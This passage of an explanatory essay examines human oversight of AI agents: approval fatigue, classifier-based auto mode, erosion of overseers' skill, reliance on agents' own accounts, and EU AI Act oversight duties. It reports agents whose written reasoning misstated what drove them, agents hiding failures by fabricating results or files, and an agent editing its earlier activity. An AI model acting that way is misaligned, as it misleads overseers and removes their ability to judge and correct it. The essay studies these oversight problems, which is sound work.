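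Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, one of which is harmful, and the user spends five seconds on each. That takes 83 minutes and gives a 13.6% chance of preventing the harm, or about ten hours for each harm prevented. Ten hours would be worth spending to save a company's only copy of its accounts, but not to avoid a minor bug.

Anthropic has made the classifier check, which it calls auto mode, the default on several plans. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. This is good evidence against asking people to approve every command, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. Whoever chose the test commands already knew they were dangerous, and the testers' declining performance suggests that they missed many through inattention. The test doesn't show whether an attentive person or the classifier would be better at spotting a new kind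 of danger.

If the classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve commands. Some of these sessions will be unusual, and the user will have had little recent practice at checking commands. Bainbridge described the same pattern in industrial plants.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. Some of these rejections must mean only that the user wanted something else. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee what the agent will do next, although Mitchell and her co-authors cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions.

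Another approach is to reserve human review for work with wider consequences. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode, but goes back to manual review for work that affects other teams. The engineer can apply this rule without recognising that a situation is unfamiliar, because the rule depends only on whose work the agent will affect.

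### How overseeing agents erodes skill

Approval fatigue is part of a larger problem that Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more of the work, their users have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build up knowledge. Developers become so distant from the code that they struggle to find even simple mistakes, and people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skills to check it. Users' roles can also conflict, because they want the agent to finish the task but are supposed to stop it when something is wrong.

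Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that ordinary autopilots don't have. Companies often train and evaluate agents using signals such as whether users approve of the results. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary sounds fluent and confident. If the company counts that approval as a success, training can favour agents that write reassuring summaries, and later users will find it harder to spot a problem. There is evidence for parts of this loop, such as users' preference for models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop only as a possibility.

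Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise, often while a long plan is under way. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because they can be wrong and can anchor the user's judgement. But the evidence on long-term effects is still limited. Some of it is developers' accounts of their own experience, and a study of reduced brain connectivity involved people writing essays, not supervising agents.

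The proposed remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Another is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. Most physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice that their AI was failing, so organisations probably can't rely on overseers to notice that their own checking has got worse. Planted errors would measure the hit rate directly, which approval figures can't do. But somebody has to think of each error first, so a good score is mainly evidence that the overseer catches familiar kinds of mistake.

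### When the agent describes its own work

A doctor can examine the patient and a pilot can look out of the window, but an agent's user often has only the agent's description of what it has done and plans to do next. If an agent wrongly concludes that a folder contains only old backups, it may ask for permission to "delete old backups". The agent has described the situation as it understands it, but the user now shares its mistake and has no reason to object.

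Agents' accounts can mislead in other ways. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which an agent's written reasoning didn't reflect what had driven its actions. In other research, agents hid failures by giving unsupported results, swapping in different sources or making up files. The AISI agent that edited its earlier activity also changed the evidence people would use to judge it.

Reading an agent's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These could give overseers information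 that the agent didn't write, although most people would need another program to interpret it.

In *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, Neely (2026) concludes from the AISI incident that people who approve an agent's actions need "independent context, not the agent's own account". For the folder of supposed backups, that context could be a list of the files and when someone last opened each one, taken directly from the computer. The open-source maintainer had something similar, because they could read the code regardless of what the fake users wrote about it.

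Complete logs would be independent too, but agents produce them much faster than people can read. Someone, or more likely another program, has to choose what the overseer sees. If that program is built on a similar model, it may leave out the same things the agent missed.

### When human values are on unfamiliar ground

Dai argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that unfamiliar situations could make people's values unreliable, as well as their knowledge. Machine-learning systems often fail when conditions change or when someone searches for inputs that fool them, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI that was trying to help could give people so much power so quickly that their values would "give essentially random answers". It could also offer them irresistible new temptations, or produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely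 persuasive.

Readers debated the idea under an earlier companion post, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*. One reply was that gut feelings protect people from bad reasoning, since someone whose theory of society calls for mass killing may still feel that the killing is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience, and gave the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. It isn't obvious whether the player may shut the game down, or whether saving it first matters if the player never intends to resume it. Leaving it running isn't necessarily safe either, because the resources it uses might do more good elsewhere.

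Another reader hoped that training would make overseers slower to act and more humble about their moral views. This reader would also often trust people in a new situation over idealised people reasoning about it from a safe distance. Dai came to think that gut feeling and deliberate reasoning should check each other.

Dai's argument is based on an analogy, and it doesn't show how often people's values would fail. Most requests from today's agents don't raise this problem. Almost anyone would agree, for example, that deleting the wrong folder is bad. The argument matters more for the off-switch game, in which the machine defers because the person knows what each action is worth. If people don't know what they want, asking them gives the machine much less information.

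AI systems have a similar problem. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who calls generalisation the "fundamental challenge of AI alignment" because smarter machines end up in environments less and less like their training. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training, meant to give a model good values and behaviour, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

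But some alignment training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude behaved better after training on documents about its principles and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, even though this material was very different from the tests. Teaching Claude why some actions were better than others could work better than only showing it examples of good behaviour. This is compatible with Lindsey's remark, since training that often generalises poorly can still generalise well when researchers use the best methods.

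As long as this training is unreliable in new situations, it is hard to justify making people follow an agent's decisions in them. Keeping a human veto may not help much either, because people's judgement also shapes the models. Lopopolo blames some bad habits in AI-written code on non-experts who rewarded them during training. An overseer with the same gaps in knowledge would approve the behaviour that training wrongly encouraged.

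### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. A system's design must let overseers stop or override it, and also understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its use. An agent that screens job applicants normally would be, but one that helps a programmer usually wouldn't.

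The latest amendments postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. For AI in products that already come under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

Article 14 comes closest to addressing unfamiliar cases where it requires that overseers be able to watch for anomalies. It provides for a stop that a person can trigger, but doesn't require the system to stop automatically when a situation is unfamiliar. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article covers how to assess someone's competence for a situation nobody has met, or what to do if nobody is competent.

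Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that rules of this kind barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. A company could probably satisfy both articles by training its overseers on mistakes its agents had already made, without finding out how the overseers would cope with a new one.
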